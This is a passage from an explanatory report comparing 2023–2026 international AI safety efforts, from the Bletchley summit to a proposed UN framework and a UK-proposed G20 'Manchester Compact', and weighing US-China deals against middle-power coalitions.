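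A one-year deadline is plausible. Governments negotiated the 1992 climate convention in about 15 months, though they did so by leaving out limits. The larger problem is who will push for an AI framework after Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He hasn't specified whether the framework should be legally binding, but he told the Security Council the next day that it should build on common ways to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In September he had warned that voluntary pauses would fail if they were isolated and nobody could verify them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

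British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to agree on the compact that year. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit in December.

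The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, so a compact there would include the countries missing from the autumn's coalitions. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of those governments could insist on weaker wording. Burnham's first guardrail is close to what both Trump and Xi have already said about human control. Washington and Beijing would be much less likely to accept independent checks on developers.

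The table places each effort on the scale that runs from joint statements to binding treaties with verification:

| | Who joined | Notable absentees | Duties | Follow-up | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, 2023** | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | None specific | A scientific report and further summits | Joint statement |
| **Seoul, 2024** | 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies | China's government | Companies set risk thresholds and stay below them | About a dozen companies published plans | Joint statement, with a voluntary code for companies |
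| **Paris summit, 2025** | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain | None specific | New Delhi summit | Joint statement |
| **New Delhi, 2026** | About 90 countries and organisations | No leading AI power | None binding | Summit in Switzerland in 2027 | Joint statement |
| **UN Global Dialogue, 2026** | Open to all UN members | None excluded | None | New York in 2027 | Talks only |
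| **Call for Control, 2026** | 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France | None on the signers; requests to companies and governments | Open to more signers | Joint statement |
| **Paris Call, 2026** | Nine governments, nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Disclose risks, publish test results, be able to shut models down | No deadlines | Weak voluntary code |
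| **UN framework** | Proposal only | Not applicable | Testing, incident reports and oversight | Guterres wants it within a year | Could become a framework convention |
| **Manchester Compact** | Proposal only | Not applicable | Four guardrails | G20 in 2027 | Probably a joint statement or voluntary code |

### Two powers first, or many?

The main argument for starting with the United States and China is that they dominate computing power. A limit on frontier development that left out either country would achieve little. Small groups also find it easier to agree. The test ban supports this approach. Three governments settled the terms in 12 days, and more than 100 others joined afterwards.

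But this strategy depends on two governments that may not want a deal. They could also agree on terms that suit them and leave others exposed, a risk Australia might have noticed in September. A bilateral deal also ends when one side leaves, whereas the Paris climate agreement survived two American withdrawals because nearly 200 other parties stayed in.

Supporters of a broad approach include Guterres, who says the UN dialogue gives every country a voice. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, argues for a coalition of middle powers. At Davos in January 2026, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and giant technology companies.

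Middle powers have some leverage. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japan supplies essential chipmaking materials, and the EU can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people. They could restrict trade with countries or companies that rejected common rules, as the ozone treaty's members did. But this would risk retaliation from the United States, which many of them rely on for defence, and none of the autumn's texts includes a threat to restrict trade. Some middle powers also want to develop frontier AI themselves. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron called for stronger oversight of AI and said in the same speech that France intended to take part in the frontier race.

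Earlier coalitions without the great powers had mixed results. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines made the weapon less acceptable, and even the United States, which never joined, largely stopped using it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons hasn't led any nuclear power to give them up. Frontier AI seems closer to nuclear weapons than to landmines, since the states outside the coalition value it highly and have most of it.

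Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a compromise to the Security Council in September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluating and verifying what frontier models can do. Countries could easily sign such a ban because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids the weapons, but verification would be new and hard to do.

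The climate talks suggest that the two strategies can help each other. Obama and Xi's announcement mattered so much partly because a worldwide negotiation was already under way, with an agreed format and a deadline 13 months later. AI has no equivalent negotiation yet, but Guterres's framework could provide one. A coalition can't limit what American and Chinese companies build, but it can do technical work that the two governments would struggle to do together. For example, the United States and China have agreed to warn each other of AI incidents but haven't publicly defined what counts as one, and the signers of the Paris Call want to agree on how to classify them. If they succeed, the two governments could use that classification without either having to accept the other's draft.
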